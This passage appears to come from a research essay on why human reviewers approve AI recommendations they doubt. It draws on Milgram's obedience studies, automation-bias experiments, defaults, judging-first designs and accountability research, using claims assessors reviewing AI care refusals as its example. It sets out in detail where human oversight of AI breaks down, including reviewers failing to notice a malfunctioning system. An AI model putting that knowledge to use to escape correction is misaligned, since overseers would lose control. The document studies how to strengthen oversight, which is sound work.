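The claims assessor's case is less clear because the earlier penalty of 2 for unnecessary care already distorts the decision in the other direction, raising the threshold for sending a patient home from 1/4 to 1/2. If a photograph doubled the weight on a fall from 3 to 6, the threshold would drop to 1/3, correcting part of the error that the penalty caused. Removing the penalty would be more reliable, since the effect of a photograph might vary with how sympathetic the patient looks.

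Closeness can even lead people to break rules on someone's behalf. Woźniak, in *Morality and ethics in interaction with artificial agents*, describes an experiment in which people played a card game with a partner, either in person or by controlling a humanoid robot remotely. Those using the robot did not cheat more for their own benefit, but they lied more often to give their partner extra money at their own expense, especially when they saw the room through the robot's camera. Woźniak thinks the camera view may have created a sense of closeness. The result suggests that people can feel close to someone who is physically distant, so working remotely need not make reviewers callous.

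A photograph may also introduce information that reviewers should ignore. Mallari and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people with a risk-assessment tool were more likely to predict high risk for black defendants. In their own experiment, however, women rated black defendants as less likely to reoffend than white ones. An organisation that added photographs to its files to make reviewers more independent could end up with decisions that depend more on race.

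### How to test closeness with AI reviewers

A clean experiment would make the affected person seem closer without giving the reviewer new facts about the case. Claims assessors could read a file and record private judgments before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. A computer would then randomly display a case number, an invented name, or an invented name with a photograph above the decision buttons. The photograph would show someone other than the patient, matched to the age and sex already stated in the file. Mallari and colleagues matched their photographs in a similar way and told the workers afterwards.

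The timing matters because a photograph shown at the start might change which recommendations assessors doubt, and researchers would then be comparing different sets of doubtful cases. If the photograph comes after the second judgment, the groups should have similar doubts, so any difference in how often they approve against their judgment must come from what they saw last. Asking assessors for another private judgment after the decision would show whether the photograph had changed their view of the case. If it had, the photograph would have influenced approvals partly by changing assessors' beliefs, even though it contained no relevant evidence.

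The experiment should keep the AI's accuracy, its stated reasons, the severity of a mistake, the time allowed and the procedure for overriding the same for all assessors. A second random assignment could separately vary distance from authority by having the manager either in the room or communicating by message. A third could determine which assessors are told that the patient will learn their name, which would help distinguish sympathy from fear of blame.

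The AI's recommendation should be right in many of the cases, because otherwise a photograph that made assessors reject every recommendation would look like a success. Some cases should also involve a second patient who needs the same nursing-home bed, with a photograph of one patient, both or neither. Researchers could then see whether closeness improves decisions or only shifts the harm to someone less visible.

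Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose a photograph reduced approval against judgment from 60% to 45%, about the same effect as the learner's presence had in Dolinski and Grzyb's study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 170 doubted decisions in each group, each from a different assessor. If assessors still doubted the AI in only a third of cases, and each reviewed a single file, they would need about 510 assessors per group. Giving each assessor many files would require fewer people, but the assessors might stop noticing the faces. Researchers should therefore record how long assessors look at each photograph, since the people in Milgram's pilot studies could see the learner and chose to look away.

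## Does the role a reviewer is given change how often they overrule?

Two assessors at the same insurer can see the same file and recommendation but have different jobs. One decides whether the patient stays in the nursing home, using the software for advice, while the other checks a decision the software has already made. Milgram's experiments suggest that a person's part in a task can greatly change their behaviour. Studies of AI have found smaller and less consistent effects, and most of these studies changed the reviewer's workload or information along with the role.

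### When someone else presses the switch

In Milgram's usual procedure, the participant both read out the word pairs and gave the shocks. Other versions gave him a different part, or put him beside two more "teachers" who were actors. Haslam and colleagues report these results:

| The participant's part | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Gave the shocks alone, on the experimenter's orders | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
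| Gave the shocks while two peers urged him to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Gave the shocks until two peers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Read out the words while a peer gave the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Chose the shock level alone | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Chose it with two peers, with the lowest of three bids deciding | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The figures for the refusing peers and for the word-reader also match Milgram's own account and the summary in *The Obedience Experiments* (Gibson, 2019).

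Only three of the 40 word-readers stopped, even though the learner's cries were as loud as in the other versions. In Haslam and colleagues' regression, the indirect role multiplied the odds of continuing by about nine (e^2.22). The true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 34, because Milgram ran only one version of this kind.

In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reports that the word-readers excused themselves by saying the responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch. He compared them to people who are "only an intermediate link in a chain of actions". But they said this afterwards, when they needed an excuse. They may also have thought that quitting wouldn't help the learner, since the other man seemed willing to carry on without them. That belief could keep someone taking part even if they felt entirely responsible.

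A claims assessor resembles the word-reader if a physician reviews every refusal before it takes effect, because someone else takes the final step. If payments stop as soon as the assessor signs, the assessor is like the person operating the switch. Even then, a manager who calls the signature a formality could make the assessor feel like the word-reader.

In another version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter left the room, and an actor posing as an ordinary volunteer told the participant to keep raising the shocks. Sixteen of 20 participants refused. The actor then took over the switches himself, and in 11 of those 16 sessions he reached 450 volts. Many of the participants who failed to stop him protested strongly, according to *The Obedience Experiments*, and those who stopped him did so by unplugging the generator or restraining him.

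This is unusually clear evidence about people who disagreed, because all 16 had refused to give the shocks themselves. Most of them still did not prevent the harm. Grabbing a stranger's arm is much harder than clicking "reject", so the proportion can't be applied to an office. Still, people may object less often when their job requires them to interrupt a process than when nothing happens until they act.

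### A colleague who refuses

When the two peers refused, 36 of 40 participants refused too. Peers who urged obedience made much less difference, raising the number who obeyed from 25 to 29, because the experimenter was already urging it. The peers who refused gave the participant the only support he had.

Seeing a colleague refuse could help in two ways. It shows that refusing is possible and that nothing terrible follows, which would help someone who already has doubts to act on them. It is also evidence that the act is wrong, which would give doubts to someone who had none. Milgram's results can't separate these, but one of Asch's later experiments with lines gives a hint. Asch had one member of the group disagree with the majority by choosing a line that was even further from the right answer. Participants' errors fell to 9%. The dissenter had given them no reason to believe the correct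 answer, so much of the effect probably came from no longer being the only person to disagree. (The majority may also have looked less trustworthy once it was no longer unanimous.)

A single refuser does not always have this effect. In Jerry Burger's partial replication of Milgram's experiment, published in 2009, an actor refused to continue at 90 volts and the participant took over. Nineteen of 30 people (63%) were then willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 28 of 40 (70%) who had seen nobody refuse. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, thinks the differences from Milgram's procedure prevent a clear explanation. Burger used one refuser where Milgram used two, and Burger's refuser quit before the learner had demanded to be let out, so participants may have thought the refuser was just squeamish.

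A colleague might therefore influence an assessor more if the assessor can see why that colleague rejected a similar refusal. If the software shows each assessor only their own cases, they may never find out that anyone else disagrees.

### Deciding, checking and watching

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision ("in the loop"), people who monitor a system and step in when something goes wrong ("on the loop"), and people who set a system's objectives and review its overall performance ("over the loop"). Reviewers in the loop can either make the decision themselves or check one made by the AI.

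Milgram came closest to studying people who decide when he let participants choose the shock level themselves. Only two of the 40 went beyond 150 volts, but nobody had ordered them to go higher, so they were under much less pressure as well as in a different role. When two peers kept bidding for stronger shocks, seven of 40 reached the maximum, even though any participant could have kept the shock down by bidding low. Only one had reached it when choosing alone, a difference just small enough that it could be due to chance. If it is real, some people with an effective veto will fail to use it because their colleagues want to go on.

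Judges clearly own their decisions, and several studies reviewed in *Man and machine* found that they often override algorithms. But judges also hear from the people involved and have more independence than most employees, so their overrides don't show the effect of the role alone.

Grzyb and Dolinski came closer to isolating the role in their 2025 experiment. They point out that Milgram's "teacher" never taught anything and was in fact an examiner. They had 40 people play this usual part, while another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllable pairs. They expected people who had taught the learner to feel partly responsible for his mistakes and so be less willing to punish him.

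Thirty-six of the examiners (90%) pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of the teachers (77.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .13), and a Bayesian analysis of the same data weakly favoured no difference. But the experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, a statistically significant difference. The teacher role may have made people more reluctant without making many more of them refuse. If so, it increased approval against judgment, because more people had doubts and most of them still went along.

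The teachers had also spent eight minutes getting to know the learner, so the bond between them may explain the result better than the role does. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this, because in earlier experiments participants had filled in questionnaires alongside the learner without becoming less obedient. That appears to conflict with the Holistic News interview, in which a shared questionnaire was the most effective way of reducing obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski suggest adding a third group that spends eight minutes on a jigsaw puzzle with the learner, which would help show whether the bond or the role explains the result.

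Instructions can change how people respond to others' answers. When Deutsch and Gerard told students they were a team, the students made roughly twice as many errors, although the researchers also offered the best teams a prize. Few experiments, if any, seem to have changed only the title or instructions of someone reviewing an AI. Researchers could easily do this by telling half of a group of assessors, "You decide, and the software advises you", and the rest, "The software decides, and you check for errors", while giving both groups the same files and buttons.

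Even those two sentences could convey different information. An assessor told to check for errors may infer that errors are rare and sensibly reject less often. The researchers would need to tell both groups how accurate the software is and that their rejections take effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists knowing that one may override as a requirement for real oversight, but learning this for the first time gives a reviewer new information about their powers, which is different from seeing the job in a new way.

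### What happens if the reviewer does nothing

A claims system can hold every refusal until an assessor approves it, or send every refusal through unless an assessor objects within a day. The assessor has the same authority in both cases, but the default is different.

Defaults have large effects on other decisions. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Changing the answer took almost no work, so effort can't explain much of the gap. People may have read the default as a recommendation, or not had a firm view.

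Professionals follow defaults too. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its prescribing software to order the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. Generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%. Most of these doctors probably had no objection to generics and had picked brand names out of habit. A default may not influence an assessor who expects the patient to fall as strongly.

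A default can also decide cases that nobody reviews. Suppose an assessor receives 60 refusals a day and has time to read 40. If unread refusals count as approved, the other 20 patients lose their care, whereas under the opposite default they keep it. The first system records 20 more approvals a day, even though the assessor's judgment and willingness to disagree are the same in both. A researcher who compared the approval rates might conclude that assessors in the first system were more deferential.

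An experiment on whether defaults affect reviewers who have doubts would have to compare only cases that reviewers had read and in which they still thought the recommendation was wrong. Allegheny County's screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the risk score was wrong, which shows that reviewers with doubts can still overrule a default.

### When rejecting takes more work

Approving usually takes one click, while rejecting often means finding the right answer or writing an explanation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves to control the errors. Participants marked each figure as correct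 or incorrect, and half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

Beck and colleagues emphasise that participants who had to supply a correction flagged fewer figures and missed more of the errors. But these participants also flagged fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After adjustment for age, attitudes to AI, time spent and other differences, accuracy was about the same in both groups. So the requirement made people more reluctant to object without clearly making them less accurate overall.

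Whether that is acceptable depends on which mistakes matter more. Four of the seven tables that counted contained an error, so 700 answers would include 400 about wrong figures and 300 about right ones. Suppose that requiring people to supply corrections leads them to catch 12 fewer errors but make 26 fewer false flags. Accuracy rises by 14 answers in 700, or two percentage points. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a false flag, as in the earlier example of a patient's fall and unnecessary care, the additional missed errors do as much harm as 36 false flags. That exceeds the harm avoided by making 26 fewer false flags, so the more accurate group does more harm overall.

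Requiring reviewers to supply the right figure did more than add effort. A reviewer who thinks a figure is wrong must go back to the table to find the right one, and may discover that the AI was correct. The reviewer has then been persuaded by better evidence, which would explain the drop in false flags. Another reviewer may be sure the figure is wrong but unable to work out the right one, and mark it "correct" to get to the next screen. Reviewers who did this would be approving figures against their own judgment, which would explain some of the missed errors. Beck and colleagues did not record private judgments, so both are possible.

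The type of error might help to tell them apart. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to spot. A person can easily correct two swapped digits, but they might suspect an error of the second kind without knowing what to type instead. If the requirement mostly reduced flags on tables with the second kind of error, people were probably abandoning doubts they couldn't back up with a number.

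Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones they flag. The work of correcting an answer would then not discourage people from flagging it. But each person would also handle only part of the process, and Milgram's word-readers are a reason to check whether the first group becomes careless when someone else deals with the consequences.

In many jobs, reviewers must write a justification when they reject a recommendation. They might then reject less often because writing takes time or because they fear who will read it. An experimenter could separate these causes by asking some reviewers to write an explanation that nobody will read, and others to type an equally long text unrelated to the case.

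### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also give their own answer before they see the AI's, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI's summary of product reviews and some of the reviews themselves. Their opinions moved further towards the summary when they read it first, while the order of the human reviews made little difference. The study measured what people thought of the product, so it doesn't show whether seeing an AI's answer first makes people defer more when they disagree with it.

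Earlier experiments found that judging first can make people rely less on an AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI and tested three ways of making them think before accepting it, which they called cognitive forcing. People either answered before seeing the advice, waited for it, or saw it only on request. Together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People liked the more effective designs less. The benefit can't all be due to judging first, because two of the three designs didn't require people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

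Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues isolated the effect of order more cleanly in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. They didn't take longer, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the difference. Committing to an answer may have made them less willing to change it, as with Deutsch and Gerard's students who wrote their answers on an erasable pad.

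Being less willing to change their mind can make a reviewer less accurate. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 70%, they disagree in 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of those and the reviewer in 7. If judging first makes the reviewer stick to their own answer in an extra tenth of disagreements, whoever is right, they lose 2.7 correct answers per 100 cases and gain 0.7. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they lose 1.5 and gain 3.5. If the AI is always wrong, they gain 7 and lose none.

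*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers performed about as well as unaided people on both kinds, so they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its help. This design changed the task as well as the order, since answering part of a question is different work from judging the whole.

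By this reasoning, judging first should help most when the AI has stopped working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports an experiment that tested almost exactly that. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

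The physicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time in the final stage, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The physicians did better than the low detection rates suggest. In the final stage every AI answer was wrong, so a physician could be right only by rejecting it. Their accuracy was 58%, so they must have rejected at least that share of the answers, even though most couldn't say that anything had changed. They seem to have judged many cases on their merits without forming a view of the system as a whole. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* were similar in this respect, since seeing three wrong answers at the start made no clear difference to how they handled the next seven.

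It is harder to explain why judging first failed. With only 48 physicians, the gap between 52% and 65% may be partly due to chance. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the final stage, which could have led physicians to a wrong first answer. Judging first protects a reviewer's own view, which is useful only if that view is good. If there were only two possible answers, a physician whose first answer was wrong would always have seen the AI agree, and so would have had no reason to reconsider.

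The experiment also tested only one skill, in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so completely. The result is a good reason not to rely on judging first to detect a broken AI. It is weaker evidence on whether judging first helps reviewers reject a mistake they have noticed, because most of these physicians apparently hadn't noticed that the AI was failing. In medicine there may be a separate reason to keep the first reading, since mock jurors were more forgiving of radiologists who had read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

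## Does holding reviewers accountable make them more independent?

Employers often respond to a bad decision by telling staff they will have to answer for the next one. In laboratory experiments, students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer mistakes when an automated aid was wrong. Researchers who tried something similar with professional pilots did not find this effect. Accountability can even increase deference if the person asking the questions wants the reviewer to agree with the software, as is often the case for the claims assessor.

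### Conditions that help

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting to have to justify a decision to someone who may judge it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People need to learn that they are accountable before they make up their minds. They should not know what the audience wants to hear, and they should have to justify how they decided, not how the decision turned out. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer and has a legitimate reason to ask. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

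These conditions matter because people who are held accountable have easier options than thinking harder. They can tell the audience what it wants to hear, if they know what that is, or defend an answer they have already committed to.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to remain anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, and were told that this person was liberal, that the person was conservative, or nothing about the person. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts in confidence before rating the policies, and half did so afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 (one-sided) to 7 (weighing several considerations and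 how they relate).

| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts written before rating | Complexity of thoughts written after rating | Policy rating when thoughts came first (higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People's thinking was most complex when they did not know the audience's views and had not yet committed to a position. Once they had given their ratings, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they mostly listed reasons why they were right. People who knew the audience's views and had time to think moved their ratings towards those views.

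Some of that movement was probably sincere. When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts people had written in confidence, the shift towards the audience became smaller but did not disappear. So people seem to have partly talked themselves into the audience's view and partly told the audience what it wanted to hear. (A list of thoughts is only a rough guide to what someone believes, however.)

People who rated the policies before writing anything down did not reliably move towards the audience's views, even though they also knew who the audience would be. Time to think apparently helped people find reasons to agree. Giving an assessor an extra ten minutes with a file could have the same effect if they already know that their manager wants a refusal.

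### An audience that favours the AI

An assessor whose manager bought the software and sets targets by it can tell from each recommendation which answer the manager will accept. Approving the recommendation is also easier to justify, because "the software recommended it" needs little further explanation, while an override needs an argument of the assessor's own. If the manager starts asking for more explanations, the assessor therefore has more reason to approve. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, similarly argues that productivity targets and approval from above turn scrutiny into routine acceptance.

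Research on other professions supports this reasoning. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had advertising agency staff take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Wilks (2002) found that auditors who knew their supervisor's preferences were more likely to provide evidence that fitted those preferences.

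Being held accountable can also lead reviewers to override an AI more often. Almog's participants followed an AI less often when they expected a researcher to discuss their use of it.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, come closest to testing how answering to someone else affects reliance on an algorithm. Their theory is about managers, but their participants were 410 online workers who estimated the value of a house they imagined owning. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others had to report its value to a lender on a loan application. Everyone made an initial estimate, saw one from an algorithm or an estate agent that was always 6% lower, and then gave a final figure. The researchers calculated the weight people put on the advice as

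(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate),

so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

When participants did not know how accurate the algorithm was, they gave its estimate a weight of 0.53 if they were deciding whether to sell and 0.72 if they were reporting to a lender. Someone who first valued the house at $300,000 would see an algorithmic estimate of $282,000. Their final valuation would then be about $290,500 when deciding for themselves and $287,000 when answering to the lender.

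Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who have to report to others want to appear objective and see algorithms as less biased. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% of those told to be objective chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate. This difference could be due to chance, although a measure that included how strongly people preferred their adviser gave somewhat clearer results. Another possible explanation is that the people reporting to a lender were just being cautious, since overstating a house's value on a loan application can have consequences. But caution should also have moved them towards the estate agent's lower estimate, and people seem to have given that estimate nearly the same weight in both situations.

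If that explanation is right, people partly used the algorithm because it made their answer easier to defend. An assessor might do the same even if their manager has no opinion about the software. However, the researchers had not predicted the difference between 0.53 and 0.72, and it mostly disappeared when participants learned that the adviser was accurate 90% of the time (0.65 and 0.70). The imagined lender made people only slightly more concerned about justifying themselves (3.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.44). Nobody gave a private final estimate, so some of those reporting to the lender may have written down a figure they did not believe.

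### Answering for accuracy in a flight simulator

The best-known evidence that accountability reduces automation bias comes from a simple flight simulator that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues used with students. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the task and how often people made mistakes when the researchers did nothing to make them feel accountable.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while also having to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. There were 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges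 and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without one missed only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were.

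In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick held students in this kind of simulation accountable for different things. Some were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for something narrower, such as how quickly they responded or how well they tracked the target. A comparison group was not accountable for anything. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy made students less likely to miss events or follow wrong instructions, but accountability for speed or tracking did not.

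Competition for attention probably explains much of this pattern. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of earlier studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people become complacent about automation when they also have manual tasks to do. Students accountable for tracking have good reason to watch the target, while those accountable for accuracy have reason to check the gauges. An assessor accountable for length-of-stay figures could likewise watch those figures closely without reading the files any more carefully.

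Skitka and her colleagues attributed the missed events to lapses in vigilance. They thought people followed wrong instructions partly because they overlooked other information and partly because they believed the aid had better judgment. If they were right, accountability mostly corrected inattention and misplaced trust, and the students had few doubts to suppress.

A smaller experiment found a similar benefit. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Each combination of conditions had only about 13 students, so this is weak evidence that accountability fully made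 up for the worse aid. The experiment also differed from a workplace, because the students made their mistakes in a game and had no employer who wanted them to trust the aid.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that a researcher who acted as an authority figure was present in both of these accountability experiments. Some of the benefit might depend on the researcher's presence, given how much the experimenter's presence mattered in Milgram's research. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner and no authority figure present, and told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards. Telling them this significantly changed how many resources they shared and both players' scores, so accountability to an absent person can affect behaviour. But it did not significantly change how prepared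 people felt to justify their decisions, and the game did not test whether they would reject bad advice.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. *Automation Bias*, in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term, also tested the effect of accountability. Airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a false indication. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

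One possible reason is that pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. A student who will never fly again after the experiment may take it more seriously when told that someone will ask about it. But a pilot has had years of training, inspections and responsibility for passengers, so an experimenter's questions may add very little. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

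The more careful pilots reported feeling more accountable, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment and did not randomly assign the feeling. The pattern therefore doesn't show that employers should make staff feel accountable in the same way. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to describe themselves as accountable, in which case making other pilots feel more accountable would not make them check more. Pilots who knew they had performed well may also have been more willing to say they felt accountable.

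The hiring experiment in *Check the box!* (2023) found a similar problem with simply telling people that a decision is theirs. Participants used an AI-based dashboard to choose suitable job applicants. Beforehand, they received general information about the system, a warning that it could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Those who were warned checked the applicants' information more thoroughly than those who got only general information, but those reminded of their responsibility did not.

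The warning gave people information about the AI that suggested checking would be useful. The reminder covered something they probably already knew about themselves, and it did not necessarily mean that anyone would ask them to explain their choices. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, which is being ready to explain one's actions to others. An assessor may be contractually responsible for every decision without ever having had to explain one.

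People who checked more chose better applicants, but this correlation doesn't show that checking improved their choices. People who received the warning also rated their own decisions more highly, which is weaker evidence that the warning helped than if they had chosen better applicants. The researchers separately varied how much the dashboard condensed the information. People who saw highly condensed data spent less time on the part of the dashboard showing it, so a neat summary may discourage checking regardless of what people are told about their responsibility.

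### Answering for the method or the result

An employer can hold an assessor accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Under process accountability, the assessor might have to show that they read the nurse's notes and considered whether anyone could help the patient at home. Under outcome accountability, the employer would judge them by whether the patients they sent home managed safely and whether those they kept in care needed it.

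Lerner and Tetlock favoured process accountability, partly because outcomes depend on luck. A patient may fall after a sensible decision or avoid falling after a reckless one. People who fear blame for bad luck may also choose whatever everyone else chooses. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers compare this to fund managers who follow the herd because "they can't fire all of us". An assessor can seek the same protection from blame by following the software.

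Outcome accountability is also easy to manipulate. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. They warn that analysts could improve their accuracy scores by adding easy predictions. Assessors could improve theirs by leaving difficult patients to their colleagues.

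Process accountability can turn into ritual, with assessors writing "reviewed all relevant information" on every form and managers accepting it. Superiors who dislike disagreement can also describe it as poor procedure. Tetlock and Mellers therefore see outcome accountability as a possible protection for dissenters, because people who take an unpopular position can later get credit for being right. If the insurer checked what happened to patients, an assessor who had rejected the software's bad refusal could show the patient's outcome to a manager who complained about the override.

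A large forecasting tournament gives some support to outcome accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that more than a thousand people were randomly assigned to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither, and made predictions for ten months. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than those with neither form of accountability. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. Process accountability led people to share knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate.

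This qualifies Lerner and Tetlock's preference for process accountability, at least for work where people eventually learn whether they were right. Forecasters can compare their predictions with events, but an insurer that counts only days of care sees the cost of an unnecessary override and not the benefit of a necessary one. In that case, outcome accountability would reward reviewers for agreeing with the software even when it is wrong.

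A rise in overrides would not show that accountability had improved anyone's judgment, because accountability can change how much evidence people require before they object without making them better at reading it. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons but need different amounts of evidence before raising an alarm. An assessor who now has to answer for every fall might reject more good refusals as well as more bad ones.

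### Checking more or speaking up

Accountability could reduce the number of wrong AI outputs that reviewers approve by making them look more carefully or by making them act on doubts they already have. Let *v* be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer checks properly, *d* the share of those that the reviewer still believes are wrong after checking, and *r* the rate of approval against judgment. If the reviewer rejects wrong outputs only after checking and doubting them, the share they stop is

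*v* × *d* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose *d* is 80% throughout. Several changes in behaviour are then possible:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs checked (*v*) | Approval against judgment (*r*) | Wrong outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before accountability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Checks more | 90% | 60% | 29% |
| Acts on more doubts | 50% | 28% | 29% |
| Checks more but gives way more often | 90% | 78% | 16% |

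The reviewer who checks more and the one who acts on more doubts stop the same share of wrong outputs, so an experiment that counted only errors could not tell them apart. Yet the first still approves 60% of the outputs that reviewer believes are wrong. The last reviewer has become both more careful and more deferential, as might happen if a manager who favours the software starts asking about every file, but the same experiment would show no response to accountability.

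The research on automation mostly concerns *v*. The flight experiments counted how often people missed events or followed wrong instructions, and the pilots who felt accountable checked their instruments more. *Check the box!* measured how thoroughly people looked at information about applicants. No one in these experiments seems to have had a manager who wanted them to follow the machine. A student who noticed that a gauge contradicted the aid could press a different button without upsetting anyone, so *r* was probably close to zero from the start. The experiments give good reason to think that the right kind of accountability reduces inattention, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it helps a reviewer who has read the file, thinks the AI is wrong and is afraid to say so.

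A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), may answer part of the question. The researchers plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand, and most of these people will have help from an AI. Some participants will be told that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is. A second experiment of about the same size will separate the effects of taking the blame for errors, having one's performance monitored, and being able to challenge the AI's output. The registry entry gives an end date of December 2027 and no results.

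Separating those three things should be useful, because an employer can monitor staff without letting them challenge the software, or blame them without monitoring them. But the main measures are how far people move towards the AI's forecast and how accurate their own forecasts become, and neither would show whether someone submitted a forecast they privately thought was wrong.

To test whether accountability makes reviewers more independent, researchers would have to introduce it after reviewers had read the file, seen the AI's answer and privately recorded what they believed. They could then tell one group that they will have to explain their decision to a manager who favours the AI, a second group that they will have to explain it to an auditor whose views they don't know, and a third group that they won't have to explain it to anyone. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that the auditor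 group would decide more honestly than the manager group. It is less clear that the auditor group would decide more honestly than the third group, since reviewers who expect no questions also have no one to please.

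## How should oversight jobs be designed in light of this?

An insurer that finds its assessors approving bad refusals has several remedies to choose from. Which one will help depends on why the assessors are approving them:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Letting reviewers approve and record a doubt | Fear of confrontation | Nobody reads the doubts, or managers use them against staff |
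| Auditing a sample of approvals as well as overrides | Only overrides attract questions | Auditors' time |
| Protecting reasonable overrides that turn out badly | Fear of blame | Careless overrides |
| Planting errors with known answers | Inattention | Reviewers' time and more false alarms |
| A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision | Deference to a colleague or to the AI | Twice the work on those cases |
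| Publishing the AI's error rates | Misplaced trust, and blame from outsiders | Reviewers may ignore good advice |
| More time to investigate | Incomplete review | More staff or fewer cases |
| Withholding uncertain recommendations | Misplaced trust and fear of blame | Some useful information is lost |
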